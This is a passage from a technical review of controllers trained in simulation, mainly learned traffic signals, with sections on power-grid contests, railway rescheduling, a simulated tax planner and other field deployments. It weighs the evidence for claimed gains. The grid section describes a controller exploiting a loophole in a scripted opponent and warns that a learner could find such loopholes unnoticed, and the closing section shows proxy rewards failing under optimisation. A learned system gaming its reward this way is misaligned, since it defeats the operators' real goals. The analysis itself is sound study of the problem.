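Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) describe the training method in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*. They modelled a four-arm junction in SUMO and adjusted the model to match 3.5 months of traffic flows and journey times from the company's cameras. The agent was a deep Q-network, which combines Q-learning with a neural network. Once a green had lasted its minimum time, the agent decided every 0.6 seconds whether to keep it or start changing to the other road. It observed only the last 12 seconds of data on occupied lanes and the state of the lights, which the junction's four sensors could supply. An emulated signal controller enforced the minimum greens and the gaps between conflicting greens, so the agent could request a change but not break these safety rules.

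For each reward, the researchers trained ten agents and kept the best. In the heaviest traffic, the average wait was 14.3 seconds with a reward for average speed that was scaled up when demand was high, 16.2 seconds with a reward for short queues, and 29.2 seconds with a reward for the change in stopped time. The model had no pedestrians, so the researchers left out the pedestrian-only stage of the signal cycle. A follow-up in simulation, *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (2020), compared 30 rewards at a Greater Manchester junction and included pedestrians.

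According to ITS International, the first junction went live in January 2020 on Manchester's Inner Ring Road, at the border with Salford, and two adjacent ones followed in mid-2020. Carey (2020) reported in *Manchester launches ‘smart junctions’ that can prioritise cyclists and pedestrians* that the regional authority, Transport for Greater Manchester (TfGM), planned 20 by the end of 2021. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a programme in a county that later tried the system, reports 15 junctions over four years.

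The first three junctions ran independently of one another. By 2021, a single agent controlled five junctions on one road, after training in a larger simulation of the area. Using one agent avoids having neighbours that keep changing as they learn, but it is practical only for a short road because the number of joint actions grows quickly with each added junction.

VivaCity's figures for the benefit vary. *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, an excerpt from VivaCity's conference paper published by Highways News, reports a 30 per cent cut in average journey times on "key routes". Elsewhere, VivaCity reports an average cut of 23 per cent through a junction, which Connecting Cambridgeshire attributes to one junction in Salford in 2021. Neither account includes the underlying data.

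The Smart Junctions 5G consortium (2023), which consisted of VivaCity, TfGM and the network company Weaver Labs, published a more detailed comparison from June and July 2022. It compared the learned policy with SCOOT, the adaptive system already in place, on the same days of the week. VivaCity's cameras recorded scrambled licence plates before and after each junction, and a program matched them to calculate journey times. At two neighbouring junctions on Chapel Street in Salford, journey times were 13 per cent shorter under the learned policy. At a pedestrian crossing near the University of Salford, they were 5 per cent shorter on a Friday and 6 per cent on a Wednesday.

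Matching weekdays removes one source of error, but the two results from the crossing are still weak evidence. The policy used a 4G connection on the Friday and an experimental 5G connection on the Wednesday. In the week of the 5G test, the crossing's sensors had an acceptable connection only 61 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the 4G sensors at the other two junctions. Journeys were nevertheless 3 per cent shorter with 5G than with 4G. The consortium attributes this to faster data at peak times but warns that the sample is small. An ordinary difference between a Wednesday and a Friday could also explain it.

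Licence-plate data also cover only vehicles. A signal at a pedestrian crossing can shorten car journeys by making people on foot wait longer, and that would count as a success in this comparison. The university's students leave for the summer during June and July, so the number of people crossing may have changed during the test.

### The Cambridge comparison

The Cambridge trial compared the learned policy with a stronger baseline. The Robin Hood junction there ran on MOVA, a British program from the 1980s that controls single junctions. Connecting Cambridgeshire's (2021) plan for the trial listed waiting times for pedestrians and cyclists, and journey times for buses and general traffic.

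Engineers recalibrated MOVA for the trial. Connecting Cambridgeshire and VivaCity's chief executive both say that the learned policy produced similar journey times for motor vehicles. They also say the system benefited walking and cycling, but give no waiting times. VivaCity says that an outside evaluator made the comparison, which would make this the only independent evaluation of a learned signal discussed here. However, the company's summary of the findings contains no figure for delay. It covers VivaCity's sensors, which the company describes as matching road loops in accuracy and providing richer data.

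Matching a well-tuned program is still a respectable result for a newer method, particularly if cameras can also detect cyclists and pedestrians. But it gives a city much less reason to expect the 23 or 30 per cent savings claimed in Manchester.

### MARLIN, Lemgo and Beijing

MARLIN, the Toronto system whose signals learn in pairs with their neighbours, came close to controlling real traffic in Burlington, Ontario. El-Tantawy and Abdulhai (2014) showed the equipment it would need, an industrial computer wired to the signal controller, and listed field testing in Burlington as a stage of the project, but gave no results from the street. *Assessment of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Hardware in the Loop Simulation* describes a test that connected a real signal controller and a small computer running MARLIN to simulated traffic at a Burlington junction. Such a test can reveal faults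 in the wiring, timing and software, but the drivers are still simulated.

The Lemgo results described earlier also came from simulation, with testing done in a second simulator instead of on the street. Only one signal learned, and the test did not cover its fallback behaviour on the street.

Beijing has a much larger deployment but has released less information about it. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) describes a system at 19 junctions in the Haidian district, where a pilot began in 2025. Cameras feed a three-dimensional model of the traffic. A large AI model analyses flows and queues and can produce about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds. When a junction is congested, the system extends a green light by 1 to 15 seconds.

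At 13 of the junctions, average speed rose by about 21 per cent and a congestion index fell by about 19 per cent. These may be two versions of one measurement, since congestion indices often compare actual travel time with travel time on an empty road, and a 21 per cent rise in speed shortens travel time by about 17 per cent. The article does not name an evaluator, give the dates compared or explain how the model learned to time signals. It contrasts the system with signal timings that stay the same all day, the weakest kind of conventional control. Later in the year, People's Daily's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明* (2026) still called Beijing's AI signal control a pilot. Neither article connects the system to CityLight, the shared policy that researchers tested on a simulated Beijing.

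### Systems that work in other ways

Surtrac calculates schedules instead of learning a policy, though it often appears in lists of AI traffic signals. *Deployment of a Plug-In Multi-Agent System for Traffic Signal Timing* (Torabi, Zalila-Wenkstern and colleagues, 2020) explains that Surtrac treats each junction as a machine and each group of approaching cars as a job that the machine can't split. Each signal receives data from its neighbours about which cars are on their way, then searches for the order of jobs that causes the least delay. Surtrac's vendor, Miovision (2023), describes an installation in Peterborough, Ontario, on a road with 23,000 to 29,500 vehicles a day. VivaCity's single-junction trial was in a different Peterborough, in England.

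Torabi and colleagues built a related system, DALI, for three junctions in Richardson, Texas. Each signal has a software agent that estimates when cars will arrive, compares possible timing plans and carries out the one with the least expected delay. In the paper's example, two cars will reach a red light in six seconds. If the agent keeps the other road green for nine more seconds and then yellow for one, the cars wait four seconds each. If it switches after three seconds and then switches back, no car waits. When a road is congested, the agent queries neighbouring agents about how a longer green would affect them before acting.

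DALI is therefore a multi-agent system, but it has no learned policy for choosing green lights. It uses some reinforcement learning to set three thresholds, which determine how much traffic counts as congestion, how long congestion must last, and how far a request for agreement spreads.

The researchers ran DALI for 260 hours, then switched it off and ran the city's existing system for another 260. Average delay was 16.7 seconds per vehicle with DALI and 27.9 without it, a difference of 40 per cent. However, weekends made up 45 per cent of the DALI hours and only 27 per cent of the others, which lowers DALI's average because weekend traffic is lighter. This can't account for the whole difference, since delay at weekday peaks was also lower with DALI, at 24.4 seconds compared with 43.2. The developers, who included two city staff, made the measurements themselves. They estimated that drivers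 saved $65,550, but the numbers they multiplied come to $56,550.

Google's Green Light analyses traffic and recommends changes to signal timings, which a city's engineers can accept or reject. The signals stay under their existing control. Marketing Stockport reports an average improvement of 9 per cent in Greater Manchester where engineers adopted the recommendations, so the figure excludes any junction where they refused. Salford Media notes that many of the region's signals give priority to buses or pedestrians, which is a good reason to refuse a change that would only help cars.

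In May 2026, TfGM selected another adaptive system, Yunex Traffic's FUSION, to manage signals across the region, according to Kurrant's *Greater Manchester Deploys Adaptive Traffic Control to Advance Bee Network Goals* (2026). Tees Valley, in north-east England, has a forecasting system under a project of the same name. Inc. Russia reports the local authority's claim that it saved 5,000 hours of delay at six junctions in a year. If each junction carried 25,000 vehicles a day, that would be about a third of a second per vehicle. Dubai's figure is even less certain, because the 10 per cent cut in congestion in Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026) is an official's expectation for a system still under construction.

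| System and place | Learned in simulation | Several agents learning together | Self-play in either sense | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VivaCity, Greater Manchester | Yes | No | No | No; VivaCity measured the results |
| VivaCity, Cambridge | Yes | None reported | None reported | Yes, according to VivaCity; no delay figure in its summary |
| MARLIN, Burlington | Yes | Yes | No | No street result |
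| Lemgo (Müller and Sabatelli) | Yes | No | No | No street result |
| Beijing, Haidian district | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No evaluator named |
| DALI, Richardson | No learned signal policy; learning sets three thresholds | Not described | No | No; the developers measured the results |
| Surtrac, Peterborough, Ontario | No | No | No | No; the vendor wrote the account |
| Green Light, Greater Manchester | No | No | No | No evaluator named |
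| FUSION, Tees Valley | None reported | None reported | None reported | No; the authority reported the savings |

None of these signal systems is a confirmed real-world use of self-play. The speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 were trained by self-play in the broad sense, so they are better evidence for shared training than any junction in the table.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing journey times before and after installation, the simplest way to judge a new controller, can mislead because traffic also changes with school holidays, roadworks and weather. VivaCity's first junction went live in January 2020, two months before the first Covid-19 lockdown, and TfGM told CiTTi Magazine that the pandemic had perhaps curtailed some opportunities for comparison. Comparing that spring with the previous one would have made the signals look more effective than they were, because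 the lockdown had emptied the roads.

Cities also tend to replace signals when congestion is unusually bad. If part of the problem was temporary, traffic will improve somewhat whatever they install.

Drivers who change routes in response to the new signals also distort the comparison. If they fill up a faster main road, the parallel street they left becomes quicker, so measuring only the main road would hide a real benefit. A study that measures only "key routes" can also overstate the benefit, because a policy can keep a main road clear by holding cars on the side streets, and the study will miss the longer queues there.

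The condition of the old controller may matter most. According to VivaCity's own paper in Highways News, SCOOT's performance often deteriorates by up to 30 per cent as its settings become outdated, because recalibration is expensive. If a journey took 100 seconds when engineers first tuned the old system and takes 130 seconds now, a new controller that only restores the 100-second journey cuts journey time by 23 per cent. VivaCity reported the same figure for its junction in Salford. A controller no better than a freshly tuned SCOOT could therefore produce such a reduction, though the match doesn't prove that SCOOT was badly tuned there. The result in Cambridge, where engineers had recalibrated the old program, is consistent with this explanation.

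The 23 per cent is still a real saving for a city that will never pay for recalibration. But the city should compare the cost of the learned system with the cost of recalibrating its existing one.

### What a sound trial needs

A trial can avoid most of these problems by alternating the controllers at the same junction. Engineers first tune the old controller as carefully as the new one. Then, for each weekday in a two-week period, a coin toss decides which controller runs in the first week, and the other runs in the second. Both controllers therefore run during the same seasons and roadworks, and on about the same mix of weekdays. Switching overnight prevents either controller from starting with queues left by the other. VivaCity reported A/B testing of this general kind at one Manchester junction in 2021, where its policy ran from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. without constant human monitoring.

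The number of days needed depends on how much traffic varies. A common rule of thumb for the days under each controller is

n ≈ 16 × (σ/d)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the daily average journey time and d is the difference the trial should detect. With this many days, a real difference of size d has about an 80 per cent chance of showing up as statistically significant. Suppose daily averages at a junction vary by 8 per cent. Detecting a 13 per cent improvement then takes about six days per controller, but detecting 5 per cent takes 41, or more than 16 working weeks for the whole trial. With the same variation, two ordinary Fridays under one controller would often differ by more than the 5 per cent reported at the Salford crossing.

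Daily alternation measures the signals' effect before drivers have had time to discover that a route has become faster and switch to it. Alternating in blocks of several weeks captures more of this response but takes longer. A city with many junctions could also choose at random which ones get the new controller first and use the others for comparison, provided the two groups are far enough apart that traffic does not shift between them.

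The evaluator should measure every approach, nearby streets, buses, cyclists and pedestrians, using instruments that neither controller depends on. On Interstate 24, the choice of sensor affected the apparent success of the warnings almost as much as the choice of controller. The analysis should also include every hour scheduled for the learned controller, even if the old one had to take over. DALI, for example, hands back control when heavy rain slows its communications. Counting only the hours when DALI was in charge would exclude some of the worst weather from its results but not from the old system's.

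### What engineers found on the street

Network connections caused much of the trouble in Salford. VivaCity's policy runs on remote servers and considers an action every 0.6 seconds, and the company classes data more than 1.8 seconds old as bad. The public 4G network usually delivered data in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. But during one week the average delay across all sensors twice rose above two seconds for about half an hour, and in another test one sensor's delay reached 20 seconds. When a sensor drops out, the program substitutes a fail-safe value. This keeps the junction safe, but the policy can't detect the vehicles or pedestrians there and performs much worse. The private 5G network was faster when it worked, but it failed often and staff had to restart it by hand. The consortium concluded that reliability mattered more than speed, and VivaCity began training its policy with imperfect data.

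Torabi and colleagues found in Richardson that the clocks in the signal controllers disagreed, so an agent that received a neighbour's message miscalculated when the cars would arrive. Some failed detectors stuck at one reading and others changed at random, and the controllers had no way to deal with either. The agents now replace such readings with estimates from past data. An agent requests a green by sending the controller a false report that a car is waiting. When the connection broke, the report stayed active, so that road kept getting the longest permitted green while all the others got the shortest. The controller now takes over after two minutes without contact. Roadworks also changed the layout of one junction during the trial, and the developers had to redefine the junction for its agent.

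Much of the work of deploying learned signals is installing equipment and getting permission. In Salford, most signal cabinets were too full for the new equipment, and engineers had to check that poles could carry the extra weight in high wind. Some installations needed night work or road closures, for which permits took up to six weeks. The consortium also found that local authorities and their contractors lacked staff who could maintain the network. In Richardson, getting permission for three junctions took two years of simulations and presentations to traffic engineers, the city manager and the city council.

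A review by Chen et al. (2022) adds that signal algorithms must detect different road users and respond to their needs safely and fairly. Torabi and colleagues cite a figure of 4 per cent for the share of American signals with even a conventional adaptive system, and attribute the low share to the price of detectors, a shortage of skilled staff and doubts about the benefits. Small improvements can still be worth paying for. By the British government's appraisal method, a 1 per cent cut in journey times at one junction saves road users about £45,000 a year, so if a trial can't distinguish a 5 per cent cut from no change, the city can't tell whether the system saves road users about £225,000 a year or nothing.

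## The same method in power grids, railways, air traffic and economic policy

Researchers have also trained controllers in simulation for power grids, railways, elevators, aircraft and tax rates. Some of these areas suit the method better than roads do, because one organisation runs the whole network or because engineers understand the physics well. Few of the controllers were trained by self-play in the narrow sense, and the most ambitious ones have not been used outside simulation.

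### Keeping a simulated power grid running

In 2019, RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, and its partners launched a series of contests called "Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN). *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which drew more than 300 participants. The organisers wanted to take reinforcement learning beyond well-studied games such as Go, poker and StarCraft.

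In each game, a program controls the grid for a week in five-minute steps. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. The game ends if any customer loses power. The program can order power stations to produce more or less, which is expensive, or change how the lines connect, which is cheap.

Changing connections works because power divides among all the available paths. Suppose power stations at A and B produce 90 and 60 megawatts (MW), a city at C uses all 150, and three identical lines join the three places. Some of A's power reaches C through B and overloads the line from B to C. Removing the line between A and B helps by keeping A's power off the overloaded line, just as removing the new link helps in Braess's paradox.

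| Line | Limit (MW) | Flow with A–B connected | Flow with A–B disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| B to C | 65 | 70 | 60 |

Programs can also split a substation in two, so that some of its lines are no longer connected to each other there. The 2020 contest allowed more than 70,000 such actions.

The score for a week is −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as a program that does nothing, and 80 for completing the week. A program could earn up to 20 more points by reducing operating costs, but no entrant earned any. The final score is the average over 24 test weeks.

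The contest has a single agent, which observes the whole grid. In one of the two tracks, an opponent disconnects heavily loaded lines at random times, but it follows a fixed script and never learns, so this isn't self-play in either sense. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) note in *MARL2Grid-TR* that most work on L2RPN has used one agent, although control of real grids is often decentralised, and they introduce a test with several agents.

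### Learned and rule-based grid controllers

*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that learned entries did best in the first L2RPN contest, which used a network with only 20 lines. An early entry introduced the rule of doing nothing until a line comes close to its limit, and every later solution has used it, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026).

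A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks in 2020. It first used simple rules to cut the list of actions to 1,000, then trained a neural network to choose among them. Finally, an evolutionary method varied the network's weights and kept the versions that survived longest, which added about ten points. Baidu scored 59.3 in the track with the opponent, and Huawei came second with 46.9.

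In the other track, which tested grids with different shares of renewable energy, Baidu's lead was much smaller. Baidu scored 51.1, and a program with no learning came second with 49.3. That program simulated each of 200 useful actions and used the results to choose one. Marot and colleagues conclude that such entries limit how much can be credited to machine learning. Even the entries in the top ten that used learning simulated their best candidate actions before acting.

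*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the 2026 contest, which uses a network of 186 lines. The controller calculates candidate actions, simulates the next ten minutes for each, and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. It completed 189 of the 208 final test weeks, and 99 per cent of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds.

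The researchers had also tried adding learned parts. A program that proposed extra actions brought no detectable gain, and a learned value function only matched their hand-written ranking. A policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They conclude only that the models they tested did not help, and other entrants may have had more success with learning.

Their controller also exploited a quirk in the contest's rules. The scripted opponent attacks a region only if all the lines it can target there are working, so the controller kept one of these lines disconnected in each region whenever the grid could run without it. The researchers measured the effect in 764 practice weeks.

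| Controller | Weeks completed | Attacks that took place |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 62 |
| Without disconnecting lines in advance | 679 | 2,378 |
| Doing nothing | 152 | 1,226 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 | 3,513 |

The controller still completed 679 weeks without the trick, so most of its success didn't depend on it. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that on a real grid, an attacker could target another line, and the grid would have less spare capacity because one line was already out of service. Here people found the loophole, but a learner trained against the same opponent could also find it, and its designers might not notice.

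None of these studies reports a learned policy switching lines on a live grid. Marot and colleagues envisage assistants that advise human operators instead of a fully autonomous system. CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists a user evaluation by Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues of one such tool for grid congestion. Such an evaluation tests whether operators find the advice useful, which a contest score can't measure.

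### Rescheduling trains in Flatland

When a train breaks down, dispatchers have to decide quickly which other trains should wait, take another track or leave later. *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020) introduces Flatland, a simplified simulator that Swiss Federal Railways and the contest company AIcrowd built for this problem. The simulator represents a railway as a grid of cells. At each step, a train can move forward, turn at a switch or stop, but it can't reverse. Two trains that meet head-on therefore block each other for the rest of the game, and other trains may get stuck behind them.

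Laurent, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Flatland Competition 2020*, explain the scoring. Each train loses one point for every step until it arrives. The score for one railway is

s = 1 − (total steps lost by all trains) / (n × t_max)

where n is the number of trains and t_max the time limit. Suppose two trains have 400 steps. If they arrive after 100 and 200 steps, the score is 1 − 300/800, or about 0.63. If the second never arrives, it loses all 400 steps and the score falls to about 0.38. Entrants had eight hours to run as many railways as they could, in order of increasing difficulty, and their scores were added together.

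| Entry | Method | Total score | Trains that arrived | Railways attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | Planning | 297.5 | 98.6% | 363 |
| JBR_HSE | Learning | 214.2 | 78.5% | 336 |
| Netcetera | Learning | 181.5 | 88.1% | 229 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | Learning | 127.9 | 66.4% | 230 |

The winning planner ranks the trains by priority and, in that order, finds each one the fastest route that avoids the trains already planned. It then repeatedly picks a group of trains, replans their routes, and keeps the new routes if total travel time falls. After a breakdown, it replans only the trains due to use the same switches and crossings as the broken-down train.

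The best learned entry, JBR_HSE, used PPO and gave all trains the same neural network weights, so this was self-play in the broad sense. The trains also learned what to put in the short messages they sent one another. The developers trained a second program to predict each train's chance of arriving, and at first let a train depart only if that chance was above 92 per cent. Limits on departures were common, because trains are more likely to block one another on a crowded railway.

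Laurent and colleagues attribute the planner's lead to its central search, which can coordinate complicated manoeuvres. Speed also explains part of the difference in total score. Netcetera averaged 0.79 per railway, close to the planner's 0.82, but it attempted far fewer railways and missed the hardest ones.

In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026), trains controlled by learned policies beat the 2020 planner in dense traffic. One policy decides when a train may depart, and another chooses its route. Both learn by imitating the trains that succeed in a look-ahead search, which the policies help to guide. AlphaZero also learned from its own search, but it played against an opponent, which the trains don't have.

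The planner still brought the most trains to their destinations when there were 7 or 10, but the learned policies did better with 80, although only about half the trains arrived. At most 5 per cent got stuck, and most of the others that didn't arrive never departed.

The planner was at a disadvantage in this test because its developers had designed it for a mixture of fast and slow trains, while Castagna and colleagues ran every train at full speed. This shortened each game and raised the peak number of trains on the move from about 46 to 64. They chose this setting to test dense traffic, and leave mixed speeds to future work. The result shows that learning can beat this planner in some conditions, but not that it would on a normal timetable.

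Researchers also combine planning with learning. *Imitation-Guided World Models for Multi-agent Train Rescheduling* (Bourgeat, Legrain and Cappart, 2026) trains separate agents to imitate a central planner, and reports gains of up to 23 per cent on difficult cases over the same learning method without imitation. ECML PKDD's *Discovery Challenges* describes a 2026 Flatland contest with separate tracks for planning and learning. The contest adds intermediate stops, trains of different speeds and track failures, which should make the comparison fairer. No learned Flatland policy described here has directed real trains.

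### Simulated workers and a tax-setter

The AI Economist, from the software company Salesforce, applies multi-agent training to income tax. Four simulated workers move around a small map, collect wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses for money. They differ in skill, and working lowers their reward. A fifth agent, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the program divides the revenue equally among the workers.

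*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how PPO trains both the workers and the planner. The workers share one policy, which maximises each worker's own benefit after tax, and the planner has a separate policy. As with neighbouring traffic signals, each side keeps changing while the other learns, which makes training unstable. To reduce this instability, the researchers first let the workers adapt to random taxes and only then start training the planner.

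The workers' training is therefore self-play in the broad sense. The planner is neither their opponent nor a copy of them, and its reward is

equality × productivity, where equality = 1 − G × n/(n − 1)

Productivity is the workers' total income, n is the number of workers, and G is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if all incomes are the same and 0 if one worker earns all the income.

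Suppose four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins. G is 0.25, so equality is 0.67 and the score is 67. If a tax leaves each of them with 17.5 coins, total income falls to 70, but equality rises to 1, so the score rises to 70. The planner would choose this outcome, even though three of the four workers are poorer. Whether a society should choose it is a political question, discussed in a later section.

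In the first version of the study, *The AI Economist* (2020), the learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher than the next best policy. That policy used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets tax rates according to the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. Compared with no taxes, the learned policy raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. In a later version, the learned taxes scored 12 per cent higher than the Saez taxes.

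The survey also describes a simpler test in which workers make one decision and the Saez formula gives the best possible tax. The learned taxes matched the formula to within statistical noise, which is a useful check on the method. The match also suggests that the planner's advantage in the larger simulation comes from features the formula leaves out, such as trade and decisions over time. If so, the value of the larger simulation's result depends on whether it represents those features realistically.

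In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model based on people's past behaviour can fail once a new policy gives them reasons to behave differently. The AI Economist partly avoids this problem because its simulated workers relearn how to behave when taxes change. They learned, for example, to shift income between tax years to pay less. But they maximise a formula that the designers wrote, and real workers may care about other things or misunderstand the tax. The simulation also has only four workers on a map, and leaves out employers, banks and the option of moving abroad.

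The researchers tested the learned taxes on people who played a simplified version of the game online for money. With these players, the learned taxes balanced equality and productivity only about as well as the Saez taxes, though they did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. The advantage seen in simulation shrank with human players, as it did for the cooks in Overcooked. No government is known to have used the system to set taxes.

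### Elevators, aircraft and AI4REALNET

Researchers have used several learning agents to run shared infrastructure since the mid-1990s, when Robert Crites and Andrew Barto trained four simulated elevators in a ten-storey building. Each elevator was an agent that decided whether to stop at a floor where someone was waiting. In one version each agent had its own neural network, and in another all four shared one, which makes the shared version an early case of self-play in the broad sense.

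All the elevators received the same penalty, based on the square of each passenger's waiting time. One wait of 60 seconds therefore counted as much as four waits of 30 seconds, which discouraged leaving any passenger waiting for a long time. After about 60,000 simulated hours, both versions did better than the conventional rules in the comparison. Crites and Barto tested them only in simulation, mainly with people leaving the building at the end of the day.

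Air traffic research uses similar methods. In 2019, Marc Brittain and Peng Wei trained simulated aircraft that shared one policy to change speed to stay a safe distance apart where routes cross or merge. They used the BlueSky simulator, which is also one of three in AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic. The other two are Flatland and Grid2Op, the simulator used in the L2RPN contests.

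AI4REALNET runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, according to *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation by the project's coordinator. Its partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, lists three forms of control to develop: people supported by AI, people and AI learning from each other, and AI alone. For air traffic, the project has a program that helps people redraw the boundaries between controllers' sectors. It uses an evolutionary search that the user can guide, so it doesn't involve self-play.

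The report also says that an agent trained by imitation outperformed deep reinforcement learning. It defines 12 evaluation scenarios and 62 measures, including operators' trust and workload. The project's partners planned to bring the grid software together on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. That is a step towards testing with operators, but neither document reports control of a live network. The project's most recent public results are from the 2026 grid contest, where at least one strong entry used no learned policy.

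### Balloons, plasma and a fighter aircraft

Controllers trained in simulation have run real hardware in several other fields. Loon, a sister company of Google, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons had no engines and steered by rising or sinking to where the wind blew in a more useful direction. Researchers from Google and Loon trained a single agent to stay within 50 km of a ground station. They added random variations to historical wind data, a form of the domain randomisation described earlier. In a 39-day test over the Pacific Ocean, reported in *Nature* in 2020, the learned policy did better than Loon's previous program.

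DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported in *Nature* in 2022 that they had trained a policy in simulation to control plasma, the extremely hot gas in which fusion takes place. The centre's experimental reactor holds the plasma with magnetic fields from 19 coils. The policy sets the voltage of every coil 10,000 times a second, and its reward depends on how closely the plasma matches a chosen shape, position and electric current. The researchers also penalised the policy for entering conditions that the simulator represented badly. The policy then controlled the plasma in the real reactor without further training and produced several different shapes. This system also used a single agent, without self-play.

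Air combat comes closest to Go. In August 2020, the American defence research agency DARPA held a contest between eight programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator. Heron had trained it against a league of its own variants, which is close to self-play in the narrow sense. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position, which a pilot in a real aircraft does not have.

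From December 2022, learned programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot, but DARPA did not say who won. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and, according to DARPA, did not need to take over in those fights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software over 21 flights, so moving from simulator to aircraft took a lot of work. DARPA's announcements do not make clear how much self-play contributed to the programs that flew.

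### Why transfer was easier in these cases

The three successes have several conditions in common, which the other systems meet only in part.

| System | Can a simulator reproduce it? | Does one organisation control it? | Is the goal easy to state? | Can researchers afford failures in tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fusion plasma | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
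| X-62A | The aircraft, but not every opponent | Yes | Yes | Yes, with safety pilots |
| Power grid | Mostly | Within each operator's area | Mostly | No |
| Railway | Partly | Often | Partly | Rarely |
| Tax policy | No | Yes | No | No |

The simulators for balloons, plasma and aircraft are fairly reliable because they are based on physics. Their errors also stay much the same whatever the policy does. The wind doesn't change when a policy learns to use it, whereas drivers change their routes in response to traffic control. An opponent in air combat does react, but the fight is close to a two-player zero-sum game, which the theory behind self-play covers.

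Loon also avoided the problem of incompatible conventions, because one organisation controlled all the balloons and could install the same program in each. The goal was simple too, since a balloon is either near its station or not, and the people who wanted it there also wrote the reward.

Power grids meet most of these conditions, yet learned policies don't control them. The equations for power flow are well known, and each part of the grid has a responsible operator. The main difference is probably that mistakes could do more harm. A wrong switch on a grid could black out a region, while a balloon that drifts away loses some hours of service and a plasma experiment lasts a few seconds and can be repeated. Grid operators also already have good calculation methods, so a learned policy has to be clearly better to justify the risk.

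Among the road systems, the speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 come closest to these conditions. One department runs them, and fixed rules limit the harm from a bad choice. An unexpected response from drivers also need not cause an immediate failure, because they still see the road and control their own cars.

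## Where the training score and the public's goals part

In Go, the score matches the goal exactly, because the rules determine who has won and a player has nothing else to achieve. Designers of game-playing programs sometimes add other rewards to speed up learning, as DeepMind did for Capture the Flag, but they can check those rewards against the number of matches won. Traffic has no final result to check against. A city wants people to reach their destinations quickly and safely, without burdening some of them for everyone else's convenience, and no detector measures that. Designers of traffic controllers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually improves when the goal does.

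The training score can be an indirect measure of what the public wants. Residents care about the whole trip, from door to door. The reward in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* adds up the delay of vehicles approaching one junction and leaves out pedestrians. The simulator, SUMO, does not report that delay directly, so the researchers use its "time loss" figure instead.

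A proxy can be a good measure for years, then fail once somebody tries to maximise it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Average speed is a reasonable sign of how well a motorway is running, because when people drive normally, speeds rise as congestion falls. A program that controls some of the cars may find ways to raise average speed that ordinary drivers never use.

### Counting cars and counting people

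Suppose a signal can give a green light to only one of two approaches, and the other will wait another 30 seconds. Approach A holds 20 cars, and approach B holds three cars and a bus with 50 people on board. Each car has one person in it.

| | Approach A | Approach B |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 20 | 4 |
| People | 20 | 53 |
| Vehicle-seconds lost if it waits | 600 | 120 |
| Person-seconds lost if it waits | 600 | 1,590 |

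A reward based on vehicle delay favours a green light for approach A, while one based on people's delay favours approach B. If the bus carried fewer than 17 passengers, approach B would hold fewer than 20 people, and both rewards would favour A.

*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, a paper from 2026, uses a reward of this kind. 

At each step, the training score falls by the number of people in vehicles that have slowed below a set speed plus the number of pedestrians waiting to cross. Over time, these deductions add up to approximately the total delay of everyone at the junction.

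Simpler rules can also favour buses. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* describes a 2022 version of max-pressure for bus lanes that gives any waiting bus the next green. In simulation, buses and private cars both had shorter average trips than under the fixed and adaptive controllers in the comparison. However, an almost empty bus can still interrupt traffic on a crowded road. A 2024 version, OCC-MP, avoids this by weighting each movement by the number of passengers, so a long enough queue of cars can outweigh a bus. It requires a count of the people on board, which a detector loop cannot measure.

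### A car that waits forever

Any reward that adds up everyone's delay has a second problem, which counting people does not solve. Suppose one car is waiting on a side street while two cars arrive on the main road every five seconds. The signal makes a decision every five seconds, and its reward is minus the number of stopped cars.

If the main road stays green, the reward is −1 at every step. Releasing the side-street car takes three steps: one to change the lights, one of green for the side street and one to change back. The number of stopped cars is 3, 4 and then 6 over those steps, and 3 in the next, after which the queue is gone. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is −10 for keeping the main road green and about −13.6 for releasing the car, so the main road stays green. Five seconds later the situation and the best choice are the same, so the car waits for as long as the traffic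 on the main road lasts.

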